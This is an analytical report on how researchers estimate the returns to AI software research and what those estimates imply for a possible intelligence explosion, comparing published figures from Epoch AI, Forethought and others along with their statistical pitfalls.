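Ho thinks better training data explains much of the gain. Better data counts as software progress under the definition of A used so far, because it reduces the compute needed for a given result. Estimates that hold the data fixed leave this contribution out. Gundlach finds an improvement of only about 1.6-fold a year when both data and model size stay fixed.

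Benchmarks can also exaggerate progress. Developers tune models to do well on popular tests, and the tuned models may not be equally good at other work. Ho expects the true rate to be somewhat lower than the measured rate, but not by much, since some of the gains carry over to new tasks.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

The highest estimates measure catch-up progress rather than frontier progress. Once a developer has reached a given capability, others can often reach it with much less compute, and catch-up progress is how fast that compute requirement falls. Frontier progress is how much the best capability achievable with a given amount of compute rises because of better software.

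*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, estimates the rate of catch-up. It combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for models from 2023 to 2025 with an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a dozen levels of the index, MIRI draws a line through the models that reached the level with less compute than any before them. The median line shows a 16-fold fall in compute a year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold. Individual lines range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. After weighing other evidence, MIRI expects a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

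Followers can catch up faster than the frontier advances because they have a stronger model to learn from and know that the result is possible. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capability and needed 3 per cent of its training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models from their data because the compute of the final training run does not reflect everything that went into them.

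In the LessWrong discussion of the MIRI analysis, a critic argued that the wide spread of slopes shows the method is unreliable. He also suspected that the result depended on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers were widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with large amounts of compute. The author repeated the calculation without them and got a weighted average of 44-fold and an unchanged median of 16-fold, and the critic withdrew that objection. He also raised the issue of reasoning models, which do more computing when they answer, so part of the compute they need has moved from training to use. But he agreed that 3-fold a year is too low for catch-up.

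AI systems that do frontier research have no stronger model to copy, so the catch-up rate is the wrong g_A for predicting whether they would accelerate progress. That rate is more useful for estimating how quickly other developers could reproduce a capability.

### Two doubling times for ImageNet

Estimates of progress in image recognition can depend on the method used. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a scaling law to ImageNet results and found that efficiency doubled every 8.95 months. Hernandez and Brown had measured a doubling time of 16 months at AlexNet's level of performance. That falls within Erdil and Besiroglu's 95 per cent interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months, so the difference could be noise.

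The gap may also exist because researchers after 2012 were competing to beat AlexNet's accuracy. Techniques that mainly help more accurate networks raise the fitted estimate but save little compute at AlexNet's accuracy, so a measurement fixed at that level will miss them.

On a balanced growth path, r equals the doubling time of research effort divided by the doubling time of efficiency. The 8.95-month figure therefore gives an r 79 per cent higher than the 16-month figure, whatever the growth of effort. If effort in image recognition doubled every 12 months, for example, r would be 0.75 with the 16-month figure, below the threshold of 1, and 1.34 with the 8.95-month figure, above it. The ends of Erdil and Besiroglu's interval would give 0.47 and 3.4.

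### How the uncertainty passes into r

The same calculation for language models gives an even wider spread. The values in the table are based on Cunningham and colleagues' assumption that research effort triples every year, so r = ln(annual gain) / ln 3.

| Estimate | Annual gain in efficiency | Range | r | r across the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, pretraining | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 to 1.7 |
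| Whitfill and colleagues, all training | 3.5 | 1.9 to 37 | 1.2 | 0.6 to 3.3 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, frontier of capability | 6 | 1 to 50 | 1.6 | 0 to 3.6 |
| Epoch AI, best guess for all training | 10 | 2 to 50 | 2.1 | 0.6 to 3.6 |

Every range includes 1, and each is too narrow because it leaves out uncertainty about the growth of effort. Ho argues that some analyses of an intelligence explosion used rates that were too low, and that correcting the rates makes an explosion look more likely.

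A higher rate of software progress raises r by this much only if the effort estimate covers the same work as the progress figure. If the 10-fold figure includes gains from better data and post-training, the effort estimate must include the people and money that produced those gains. Dividing the 10-fold figure by the growth of pretraining research alone could overstate r.

An error in the compute figures can distort the estimate of r in two ways. In the calculation based on time horizons, suppose that training compute quadruples every year but is recorded as growing fivefold. The software residual falls from 1.23 to 1.01. If the analyst also uses training compute as a stand-in for research effort, measured effort growth rises from 1.39 to 1.61. The estimate of r then drops from 0.89 to 0.63 solely because of the measurement error. The risk is greatest for recent models, because estimates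 of training compute have been especially uncertain since 2024.

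## Measuring how much research goes in

Estimating r also requires the growth rate of research effort, g_R. People, chips that run experiments and AI systems that write code all contribute to research effort, but they have no natural common unit. An analyst can use one of them as a proxy for the total, or weight each and combine them.

The estimated returns to research effort, r, depend as much on how effort is measured as on how software progress is measured. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, r is about 1.6 if measured effort doubles every year and about 0.8 if it quadruples.

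### Counting people

Headcount is the easiest measure to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite Epoch AI data in which total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, found the same range for OpenAI and Anthropic between 2022 and 2024. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, uses the documents Anthropic filed in 2026 to sell shares to the public, and reports that its headcount rose more than fivefold between December 2024 and September 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

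All these figures include sales staff, lawyers and recruiters. Whitfill and Wu took theirs from PitchBook, a business database that does not separate researchers and engineers from product and operations staff, so they had to assume that the mix stayed constant. If a laboratory's staff grew ninefold in two years while researchers fell from half of the total to a third, the number of researchers would grow only sixfold, or about 2.4-fold a year instead of threefold. If software also improved threefold a year and effort were measured only by the number of people, r would be 1.2 when counting researchers, rather than 1 when counting all staff.

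Headcount also gives a new graduate the same weight as a leading scientist. Dividing research spending by the skilled wage, as Bloom and colleagues did, avoids this, because a researcher who earns twice the going rate counts as two. This method is risky for AI companies because of how they pay. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's staff cost $1.711 billion, about 3.5 times as much as a year earlier, and nearly two thirds of that was stock (TechRadar, *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, 2026). If headcount grew about 2.5-fold in that time, the cost per employee rose by about 40 per cent. Dividing by an ordinary skilled wage would count most of that rise as extra research. Some of it may reflect better hires, but some probably reflects only a higher company valuation.

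When payroll data is unavailable, research effort is often measured by counting papers and their authors. These counts work tolerably for academic fields that publish most of their work. Commercial laboratories keep much of their best work secret, so their paper counts can stay flat while their research expands. Papers are also partly an output of research, which makes them an awkward measure of input.

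### Counting compute

Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of the world's AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and Cunningham and colleagues use this estimate as a stand-in for experimental compute. But the total includes chips that serve customers, and the split between customers and research can change quickly. Anthropic's spending on compute rose 3.8-fold in a year, from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. The part that went to training, research and internal use rose nearly fivefold, from at least $1.20 billion to at least $5.93 billion, based on estimates in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

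Even the research part is hard to measure. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that one frontier laboratory's 2026 accounts show at least 73 per cent of compute spending going to uses other than serving paying customers. Removing free users from Anthropic's figures reduces that to about 66 per cent, the share that corresponds to the $5.93 billion. This share includes safety research, and whether that belongs in R depends on whether it also makes models more capable, which Gan considers possible.

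The final training runs that produce released models use a small share of this compute. Epoch AI estimated that about 10 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to other work, such as experiments and training runs that never led to a product. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) cites an estimate by Denain and Wu that final runs take between 10 and 23 per cent of R&D compute spending at three AI companies. Morrison, Smith and Strubell also measured their own openly documented development work and found that reporting only the final runs would understate its environmental impact about fivefold. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reports that the final runs for Moshi, an open speech model, took between 0.9 and 15.5 per cent of the compute, depending on the component and the stage of training.

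These proportions come from very different organisations, so it seems safe to conclude that final runs are a small part of R&D compute. Nearly all cover a single period, so they are little help in estimating growth. If a laboratory's other R&D compute rose from four to nine times its final-run compute over two years, its annual growth factor was 1.5 times that of final-run compute.

Whitfill and Wu had to assume that the ratio of research compute to training compute stayed constant. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to four laboratories in every year from 2014. Their estimate of research compute is therefore always a third of their estimate of training compute, and grows at the same rate. Their ratio of one to three is also very different from Epoch AI's nine to one. The definitions probably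 differ, since Epoch AI counts training that never reaches a product as experimental work.

Spending and hardware counts both overstate how much computation goes into experiments. Morrison and colleagues cite Denain and Wu's observation that chips are typically less busy during R&D than during final training runs. This affects measured growth only if the gap changes over time.

### Counting AI researchers

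Inference compute used for research is the newest input and the least documented. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much any laboratory spends on it, but they quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of research compute used for internal coding inference, meaning AI models writing code for its staff, "grew 100-fold" over six months.

Rai reports, citing Anthropic's filing, that the value of the company's internal use of Claude, its AI model, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. In April, that value passed the company's monthly staff costs, excluding stock pay.

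That comparison values Claude at the prices customers pay, so it doesn't show that AI labour had become as large an input as human labour. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving for each dollar of revenue. Staff costs other than stock were about $200 million a month in the third quarter, so Claude use of equal value would have taken roughly $30 million of compute a month. That is about 3 per cent of the roughly $1 billion a month the company spent on training, research and internal use, or about 2 per cent if all staff costs are added to the total. The share must have risen considerably by September. Sales and operations staff also use Claude, so some of the use was outside research.

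Anthropic has more demand than chips, so using a chip to write code for its engineers or to run an experiment means giving up revenue from customers. This is a reason to value inference at the higher price, but an analyst who does so would also have to value experiments at what those chips could have earned, which leaves inference at about 3 per cent of research compute.

### Combining the inputs

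The weights can come from what laboratories spend. Suppose a laboratory wants to reach a given level of research effort R as cheaply as possible, using amounts X₁, X₂ and so on of inputs with prices p₁, p₂ and so on. At the cheapest mix, the last dollar spent on each input adds the same amount to R. Otherwise the laboratory could move a dollar from one input to another and get more research for the same money. So for every input i,

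p_i = μ × ∂R/∂X_i

where μ (mu) is the same for all inputs. Multiplying both sides by X_i and dividing by total spending gives the input's share of spending, S_i:

S_i = (∂R/∂X_i × X_i) / (the sum of the same product over all inputs)

If doubling every input doubles R, the sum at the bottom equals R. The right-hand side is then the elasticity of R with respect to input i. The growth of effort is therefore a spending-weighted average:

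g_R = S₁g₁ + S₂g₂ + S₃g₃ + …

Cunningham and colleagues point out that we can assume, without loss of generality, that doubling every input doubles R. R is only an index, and the duplication exponent λ already covers any shortfall between doubling research effort and doubling the rate of discovery.

By the same result, g_R equals the growth of R&D spending minus the spending-weighted growth of prices, because spending grows when laboratories buy more of each input or when prices rise. Spending is an attractive measure because firms already track it for budgets and tax. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies report compute as a share of total R&D spending, and rates this as highly feasible for the same reason.

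The price index is harder to choose. Cunningham and colleagues know of no ready-made index that suits AI research, because compute gets cheaper quickly while wages do not. If a laboratory's spending on research compute rises fivefold in a year and the price of compute falls by 30 per cent, the laboratory ends up with about seven times as much compute. An index based on consumer prices would not capture that price fall, so it would make r look too high.

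### When laboratories do not minimise cost

Cunningham and colleagues argue that spending shares remain informative even when a firm doesn't use the cheapest mix of inputs, because they show what the firm believes each input is worth. But a firm can know the best mix and be unable to buy it. Anthropic told investors that it has consistently been short of compute, and it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead.

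Suppose such a laboratory spends equally on people and compute, but another dollar of compute would add twice as much research as another dollar of salary. The elasticities are then one third for people and two thirds for compute, not the one half each that spending shares imply. If people double and compute quadruples every year, effort grows 3.2-fold a year, but an estimate based on spending shares would be 2.8-fold. If software triples every year, that estimate would put r at 1.06 when it is actually 0.95.

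Shares also change over time, depending in part on how easily compute can replace people. A 2024 Epoch AI estimate put researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 are consistent with a third as an upper limit. Its staff, including those outside research, cost about $3.1 billion and its compute cost $5.93 billion, so staff made up about a third of the two combined. If only half of the staff cost was for research, the share falls to about a fifth. Neither figure includes what laboratories pay outside suppliers for training data, for which Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates.

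### What the figures imply for r

The table weights people at one third and compute at two thirds, excludes AI researchers for now, and assumes that software efficiency triples every year.

| Yearly growth of inputs | Yearly growth of effort | r |
|---|---|---|
| People 3-fold, compute 3-fold (Cunningham and colleagues) | 3.0-fold | 1.0 |
| People 2-fold, compute 3.3-fold | 2.8-fold | 1.07 |
| People 2.5-fold, compute 4.9-fold (Anthropic) | 3.9-fold | 0.80 |

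Anthropic's compute figure is in dollars, so any fall in chip prices would mean that effort grew faster, which would lower r further. But software may be improving faster than threefold. With the tenfold gain that Ho considers most likely for all of training, r in the last row would be about 1.7.

Adding AI researchers makes a large difference even if they take little of the money. A 100-fold rise in six months is 10,000-fold a year, a continuous growth rate of 9.2. Suppose, hypothetically, that coding inference takes 5 per cent of research spending and grows at that rate, while people and other compute still triple:

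g_R = 0.95 × ln 3 + 0.05 × 9.2 ≈ 1.50

Effort would then be growing 4.5-fold a year, and r would be 1.10 / 1.50, or about 0.73. OpenAI's figure is also a share of research compute, so if research compute tripled over the year, inference grew even faster and r would be about 0.70.

Cunningham and colleagues mention the OpenAI figure but keep g_R at ln 3, partly because they do not know the shares and think the inference share is still low. There are stronger reasons not to rely on 0.73.

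Each input's growth should be weighted by its share of spending at the time the growth took place. If inference ended the six months at 5 per cent of spending after a 100-fold rise, it began at 0.05 per cent, and most of its growth came while its share was very small. If the weight rises with the share, research effort grows about 3.3-fold a year and r is 0.93. An r of 0.73 would be right only if 5 per cent were the average share over the period, which would require inference to reach about 23 per cent by the end. In either case, inference could not keep growing at this rate, because another 100-fold rise would take its spending above the whole research budget.

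Discoveries also lag behind effort. Suppose that λ and β are both 1, so that the true r is 1, and that the growth of effort jumps from threefold to 4.5-fold a year and stays there. Software progress starts at threefold a year and speeds up only gradually. The ratio g_A / g_R would be 0.73 on the day of the jump, about 0.85 six months later and 0.92 after a year, even though r was still 1. Dividing an old rate of software progress by a new, higher rate of effort growth understates r in the same way. The threefold rate of software progress comes from models released up to 2023, before AI systems wrote much of any laboratory's code.

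### Whose research counts

A laboratory improves its software partly by learning from other people's work. It reads academic papers, studies open models and hires from its rivals. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's simulation of AI and the economy, measures research in dollars invested and has an optional setting for benefits the investor doesn't take into account. In that setting, firms do too little research, but each can still choose the cheapest mix of inputs for the research it does. Such spillovers therefore don't change the cost-share result, but they make one company's payroll a poor measure of the effort behind its progress.

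Whose research effort to count depends on how software progress is measured. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated progress from models by many developers, so the matching effort is that of everyone whose ideas went into those models. When an engineer moves from one developer to another, such as from OpenAI to Anthropic, the field's headcount stays the same.

Open research probably grows more slowly than research at the leading laboratories. Suppose that half the useful effort comes from laboratories whose research triples every year, and half from universities and open projects whose research grows by 50 per cent a year. Total effort then grows about 2.1-fold a year at first, and with software tripling each year, r is 1.5 instead of 1. But if the two kinds of effort simply add up, the laboratories' share reaches nearly 90 per cent after three years, and the growth of total effort approaches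 threefold a year.

Forecasting a single laboratory's progress requires estimating how much faster its software would improve if it doubled its own research effort while everyone else's stayed the same. Comparing the laboratory's growth in efficiency with its growth in effort does not measure this, because some of the efficiency gain came from outside ideas. Suppose a laboratory's effort and software efficiency both triple every year, but its efficiency would have grown 1.5-fold on borrowed ideas alone. Its own research accounts for a twofold gain, so the returns to its own effort are about 0.63 instead of 1.

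## Published estimates of the returns parameter

Few researchers have estimated r for software from software progress and research effort. Most of the measured values come from *Estimating Idea Production*, in which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated r for five kinds of software. In March 2025, Forethought adjusted one of those values to suit automated AI research. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) followed in August with a more detailed calculation. The most recent value, 1, comes from Cunningham and colleagues.

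| Source | Domain | Research input | Measure of progress | r | Above 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Estimating Idea Production*, 2024 | Computer chess | Tests of proposed changes | Computing time for a given strength | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) | No, but 1 is within the margin of error |
| *Estimating Idea Production*, 2024 | Image recognition | Authors of papers | Training compute | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) | Probably |
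| *Estimating Idea Production*, 2024 | Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | Training examples needed | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) | Probably |
| *Estimating Idea Production*, 2024 | SAT solvers | Authors of papers | Solving speed | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) | Yes |
| *Estimating Idea Production*, 2024 | Linear programming | Authors of papers | Solving speed | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) | About even odds |
| Forethought, March 2025 | AI software, hardware growing | Researchers | Efficiency and capability | 1 to 4 | Probably |
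| Forethought, March 2025 | AI software, hardware fixed | Researchers | Efficiency and capability | 0.5 to 2 | Could be either |
| Forethought, August 2025 | AI software around 2030, hardware fixed | Research labour | Efficiency and capability | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) | About 60 per cent likely |
| Forethought, August 2025 | AI software, running efficiency only | Researchers | Number of copies that fixed chips can run | 1 to 2 | Probably |
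| Cunningham and colleagues, 2026 | Language models | People and compute | Training compute | 1 (no interval) | At the threshold |

The intervals for the four measured fields each cover 90 per cent of the probability. Forethought's interval, 0.4 to 3.6, is the full range it allowed in its simulation.

### Computer chess

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers estimate how much stronger each update makes it. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho used 255 measurements of its strength between 2013 and 2024. By the rule they used, doubling Stockfish's computing time adds 99 points to its Elo rating, the usual measure of chess strength, so they counted an update that adds 99 points as one doubling of A. They measured research effort by the number of tests that the developers ran on proposed changes each day.

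The best fit gave a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48. Doubling the number of tests raised the rate of progress by about 31 per cent, while each doubling of efficiency cut the rate for a given number of tests by about 28 per cent. The ratio of λ to β is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 and a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.53 to 1.12. If research effort rose in proportion to efficiency, these exponents would make each doubling take about 6 per cent longer than the last.

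Dividing Stockfish's annual efficiency growth of 55 per cent by the 23 per cent annual growth in the number of tests gives a ratio of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. This simple ratio is valid on a balanced growth path, and Stockfish was evidently not on one. The other fields lack data detailed enough for the same check. If the simple ratio for image recognition, 1.45, were too high by the same factor, the true value would be about 0.5.

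Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives chess more weight than the other four fields because the chess data is better. It treats the chess result as weak evidence against self-sustaining acceleration, provided AI research resembles work on chess engines.

The resemblance is doubtful for two reasons. First, Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to judge positions. The test count leaves out the wider research on neural networks that made this possible, so some of the gain attributed to Stockfish's developers may be due to other people's work. Second, the Stockfish estimate measures research input by the number of experiments, while the other estimates use the number of people. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips could propose far more changes than before, but they could test more of them only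 if each test needed less computing power.

### Four fields with one growth rate each

For each of the other four fields, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho had only an average rate of software progress over several years. They measured effort by using OpenAlex, a database of academic papers, to count the different authors who published on the subject. They began with a wide range of possible values for r, from about 0.03 to 37.5, and used the average rate to narrow it for each field.

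The table shows what went into each estimate. The doubling times for authors follow from the doubling times for efficiency and the simple ratios.

| Field and period | Efficiency doubled every | Authors doubled about every | Simple ratio | Median r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012 to 2022 | 9 months | 13 months | 1.45 | 1.44 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015 to 2019 | 11 months | 18 months | 1.66 | 1.58 |
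| SAT solvers, 1997 to 2018 | 2 years | 8 years | 4.17 | 3.54 |
| Linear programming, 1998 to 2018 | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.51 | 1.08 |

A SAT solver is a program that looks for a way to make a logical formula true. These solvers have the highest r in the table even though their efficiency doubled less than half as often as that of image recognition. Their r is high because the number of authors in the field doubled only about every eight years.

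The two-year doubling time for SAT solvers is also the least well-supported number in the table. It comes from a statement in another paper's abstract that progress in algorithms had mattered at least as much as progress in hardware. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho combined this with the usual two-year doubling of Moore's law. They note that progress has been much faster on some SAT problems and much slower on others. The interval of 1.28 to 6.90 treats the two-year figure as exact, so the true uncertainty is larger. Epoch AI's summary describes none of the four medians above 1 as statistically significant, although the interval for SAT solvers lies wholly above 1.

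Linear programming solvers, which find the best plan under a set of constraints, became about nine times as fast in 20 years. The simple ratio puts r at 1.51, but accounting for noise in progress lowers the median estimate to 1.08, and the middle half of the distribution runs from 0.68 to 1.51. The probability that r exceeds 1 is close to 50%.

In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns by trial and error, and researchers measure its efficiency by how many trials it needs. Forethought cites efficiency doubling times of 10 to 18 months for Atari games, depending on the level of play. With the same growth in authors, the simple ratio would be 1.8 for a doubling time of 10 months and 1.0 for 18 months.

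Epoch AI also warns that the threshold of 1 does not strictly apply to image recognition or reinforcement learning, because the threshold concerns the compute needed to run AI researchers, while the data in those two fields measure training efficiency. In this respect, the threshold applies better to chess engines, SAT solvers and linear programming, but they are much less like modern AI.

### From image recognition to AI research

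In a March 2025 Forethought paper, Eth and Davidson start from the image-recognition estimate, which they round to 1.4 with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. They consider it more relevant to advanced AI than the results for chess, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers or linear programming. They also mention a preliminary internal analysis by Epoch AI in which r for language models was as high or higher, but they give no figure.

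They support the choice with a rough calculation for algorithms of all kinds. In a study of many families of algorithms, the median family became 28 per cent more efficient a year on large problems. Between 1970 and 2014 the number of programming jobs in the United States rose about 12-fold, and the number of computer science degrees rose 20- to 25-fold. They treat this as growth of about 7 per cent a year, and dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4. They advise particular caution with this figure, which is warranted because most programmers do not invent algorithms, and because close to half of the families had hardly improved, which would put r for those families near zero.

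Eth and Davidson adjust the estimate of 1.4 upward for two reasons. First, gains from better training methods multiply with other gains, such as those from fine-tuning a trained model, giving it tools, or making it produce text faster. They think this could raise r by up to a factor of two. Second, software progress makes AI systems more capable as well as cheaper, which could raise r by up to another factor of two. Applying both factors in full would give 5.6, but their best guess is roughly 1 to 4. For comparison, they cite earlier estimates of about 7 for computing hardware and about 5 for graphics chips, which they think may be somewhat too high.

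Eth and Davidson then halve the range to 0.5 to 2, because all the historical data come from a period in which computing power was growing fast. With fixed hardware, researchers could not keep running more and larger experiments or look for methods that work only at untried scales. Eth and Davidson see several ways to work around this limit. For example, better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and small experiments can often predict the results of large ones. They would put r nearer 0.5 if progress needs large experiments and nearer 2 if improvements that need little computing power, such as better prompts and tools, can achieve a lot.

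### Five steps from 1.4 to 1.2

Forethought's August paper starts from the same 1.4 and replaces the broad ranges with a number for each adjustment.

| Step | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of training image-recognition systems | starting value | 1.4 |
| Better software also makes AI researchers more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Improvements after pretraining | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
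| No new hardware scales to explore | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before full automation | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The doubling for capability assumes that if a developer becomes twice as efficient at training and uses the gain to train a better model, the benefit equals two doublings in the number of AI researchers. Small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Forethought gives more weight to the experiments but settles on 2. The figure of 1.45 for improvements after pretraining is also a judgement. Faster thinking could be very valuable, but gains from repeatedly improving the same underlying model may run out quickly.

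Davidson lowers r from 3 to 1.7 to remove the gains that depended on new hardware scales. The correction multiplies r by 9/16, the ratio of the two ImageNet doubling times in months. If the difference between those doubling times is only noise, the correction removes too much. Without the correction, the final estimate would be about 2.1.

The last step adjusts r for the progress expected by about 2030, so 1.2 is a forecast for that date. Forethought assumes that software is about ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) from its limits, and that r falls by the same amount with each order of magnitude of progress until it reaches zero. It allows for three by 2030, which reduces r by 0.5. In a version of the simulation that starts with today's AI systems, Forethought skips this step and uses a median of 1.7, with a range of 0.57 to 5.1.

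The final value is close to the starting value only because large adjustments nearly cancel. Together, the two upward steps multiply r by 2.9 and the three downward steps by about 0.3. A modest change to any step can move the result across the threshold. The table shows some alternatives, with the last step treated as a 30 per cent reduction.

| Change to Forethought's assumptions | Final r |
|---|---|
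| None | 1.2 |
| Capability factor of 1.7 instead of 2 | 1.0 |
| Capability factor of 2.5 instead of 2 | 1.5 |
| No gain from improvements after pretraining | 0.8 |
| No loss from fixed compute for experiments | 1.6 |
| Half the returns lost from fixed compute for experiments | 0.8 |

The last row follows from another assumption in Forethought's simulation, that research labour and experimental compute have equal weight in producing progress. If both had been growing at the same rate, freezing compute would halve the growth of research effort, and r would fall from 4 to 2 instead of to 3. Forethought defends the smaller reduction by arguing that the most important experiments are about as large as the training runs of leading models. These runs have grown with the supply of compute, so laboratories have not been able to run more such experiments each year. Improvements after pretraining also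 depend less on large experiments. The defence is reasonable, but nobody has measured how much smaller these factors make the reduction.

Forethought represents its uncertainty about r with a log-uniform distribution from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives a 58 per cent probability that r is above 1. This probability depends entirely on the chosen range. A range of the same proportional width with a geometric midpoint of 0.8, from about 0.27 to 2.4, would give 40 per cent.

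An appendix to the August paper gives an alternative estimate that avoids the most speculative step, the conversion of capability into extra researchers. It starts again from 1.4 and counts only the extra copies of an AI system that the same chips could run. Making training four times as efficient makes running a model between two and four times as efficient, so Forethought reduces r to about 1. It then raises the estimate to between 1 and 2 to account for techniques that make trained models more efficient to run, such as storing their numbers with less precision or sending easy tasks to smaller models.

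Forethought takes this as a sign that r is fairly likely to be above 1 even if capability gains aren't counted. But the calculation leaves out the three downward adjustments in the main estimate. If they applied equally here, the range of 1 to 2 would fall to about 0.3 to 0.6.

### Why the values differ

Some of the spread comes from the data, especially from how researchers count effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho point out that while a field is young, a narrow count often grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from a smaller base. For image recognition, they counted authors whose papers OpenAlex had classified under both computer vision and deep learning, a group that doubled every 13 months. If they had counted a broader group that doubled every 20 months, the simple ratio would have been 2.2. They say their results are sensitive to such choices and that the available data cannot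 show which choice is right.

Both Forethought papers start from the same image-recognition estimate. Their figures (ranges of 1 to 4 and 0.5 to 2, and values of 1.7 and 1.2) differ from that estimate and from each other mostly because of Forethought's judgements about which adjustments to include and how large they are.

Two estimates can look closer than they are because they define returns differently. The August paper's 1.2 measures the returns to research labour alone. Its median assumptions are a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.25, which give a λ/β of 2.4. Weighting labour and compute equally halves this to 1.2. Cunningham and colleagues' value of 1 measures the returns to people and compute growing together, so the comparable figure is 2.4. If compute were frozen and labour had a weight of one half, their r of 1 would become 0.5 by Forethought's definition, and progress would fade.

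Estimates of r also depend on the unit of effort. An r estimated from author counts can be used in the software equation in *GATE*, which measures effort in dollars, only if spending per author stays constant. If spending per author in image recognition had risen by 20 per cent a year, for example, measuring effort by spending would lower the simple ratio from 1.45 to about 1.13.

The estimates therefore fall on both sides of 1, but they provide less evidence than their number suggests. Both Forethought papers use the same doubling time for image recognition and the same count of authors, and Davidson worked on both. An error in the author count would affect the estimates in both papers. If the effective number of researchers had doubled every 10 months instead of every 13, the simple ratio for image recognition would be 1.1, and the August paper's central estimate would fall just below 1.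 The range of 1.2 to 1.9 that Chan, Winter and colleagues took from published work in 2026 adds no new measurement.

The chess estimate uses no image-recognition data for its inputs or its outputs. Cunningham and colleagues' value doesn't use that data either, because it is based on growth in language-model efficiency and in the resources of leading laboratories. It describes the systems that would do automated research more closely than any other value in the table, but it depends on two rough growth rates that happen to be equal.

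## Statistical problems in estimating the parameter

Cunningham and colleagues calculate an r of 1 by dividing one growth rate by another. Fitting Jones's equation to the data properly is hard, because in most fields efficiency and effort have risen so smoothly together that researchers can estimate little from the historical data beyond the ratio of their growth rates. A correlation between the two also does not show that more research caused more progress.

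### Smooth trends reveal only a ratio

Suppose that research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year for ten years. Jones's equation fits this history perfectly with λ and β both at 1, and equally well with both at 0.5 or both at 0.2 if the constant θ is adjusted. The history fixes r at 1 but gives no information about the size of either exponent.

The missing information about λ matters as soon as research effort departs from its trend. If AI systems raised effort tenfold overnight, progress would at first be ten times as fast with a λ of 1, 3.2 times as fast with a λ of 0.5, and 1.6 times as fast with a λ of 0.2.

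Real series fluctuate around their trends, and the exponents λ and β can be estimated separately if the fluctuations are large enough. *Estimating Idea Production* gives the rule of thumb that, if the logarithms of efficiency and effort have correlation ρ, n observations are worth only about n × (1 − ρ²) for this purpose. In the US productivity data of Bloom and colleagues, the correlation is 0.974, so the 67 yearly values from 1948 to 2014 are worth about three.

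Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho fitted both exponents to these data anyway, and estimated λ at 1.3 (standard error 0.8) and β at 5.4 (standard error 2.5). When they refitted the model to 100 artificially varied versions of the data, six of the refits gave a negative λ, which would mean that hiring researchers slows progress. Without those six, r is fairly well determined at 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06.

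A λ of zero also fits the data tolerably (p = 0.13), so the data provide only weak evidence that the number of researchers affected US productivity. This weakens the claim that ideas are getting harder to find, because if λ were zero, steady productivity growth would imply a β of zero too. There are good reasons to think research drives productivity, but they come from outside this dataset.

### How the method changes the answer

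The growth-rate ratio can be calculated from only two averages. It is exact on a balanced growth path, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho show that it also works well off that path if effort rises steadily and λ is large. Bloom and colleagues use a variant that sets λ to 1 and compares research productivity in two separate decades. The variant's error is only a few per cent for the US data, but Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho advise against ever using it because the error can be large when the sampling periods are long.

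A regression uses more of the data. Taking logarithms of Jones's equation gives

ln(growth rate of A) = ln θ − β × ln A + λ × ln R

An analyst estimates λ and β by finding the values that best fit data from many short periods. The periods must be short enough for effort to stay nearly constant within each one. Efficiency must also rise in every period, because zero or negative growth has no logarithm. US productivity fell between 1976 and 1983, so the method cannot be used on the US data. Longer periods would hide the fall, but effort would then change too much within each one.

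Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho prefer to include randomness in the equation itself. In their model, doubling R^λ makes the process run twice as fast, so a month brings twice as much expected progress and correspondingly more random variation. They estimate λ, β and the amount of randomness by maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed series most probable. This method can handle periods in which efficiency falls.

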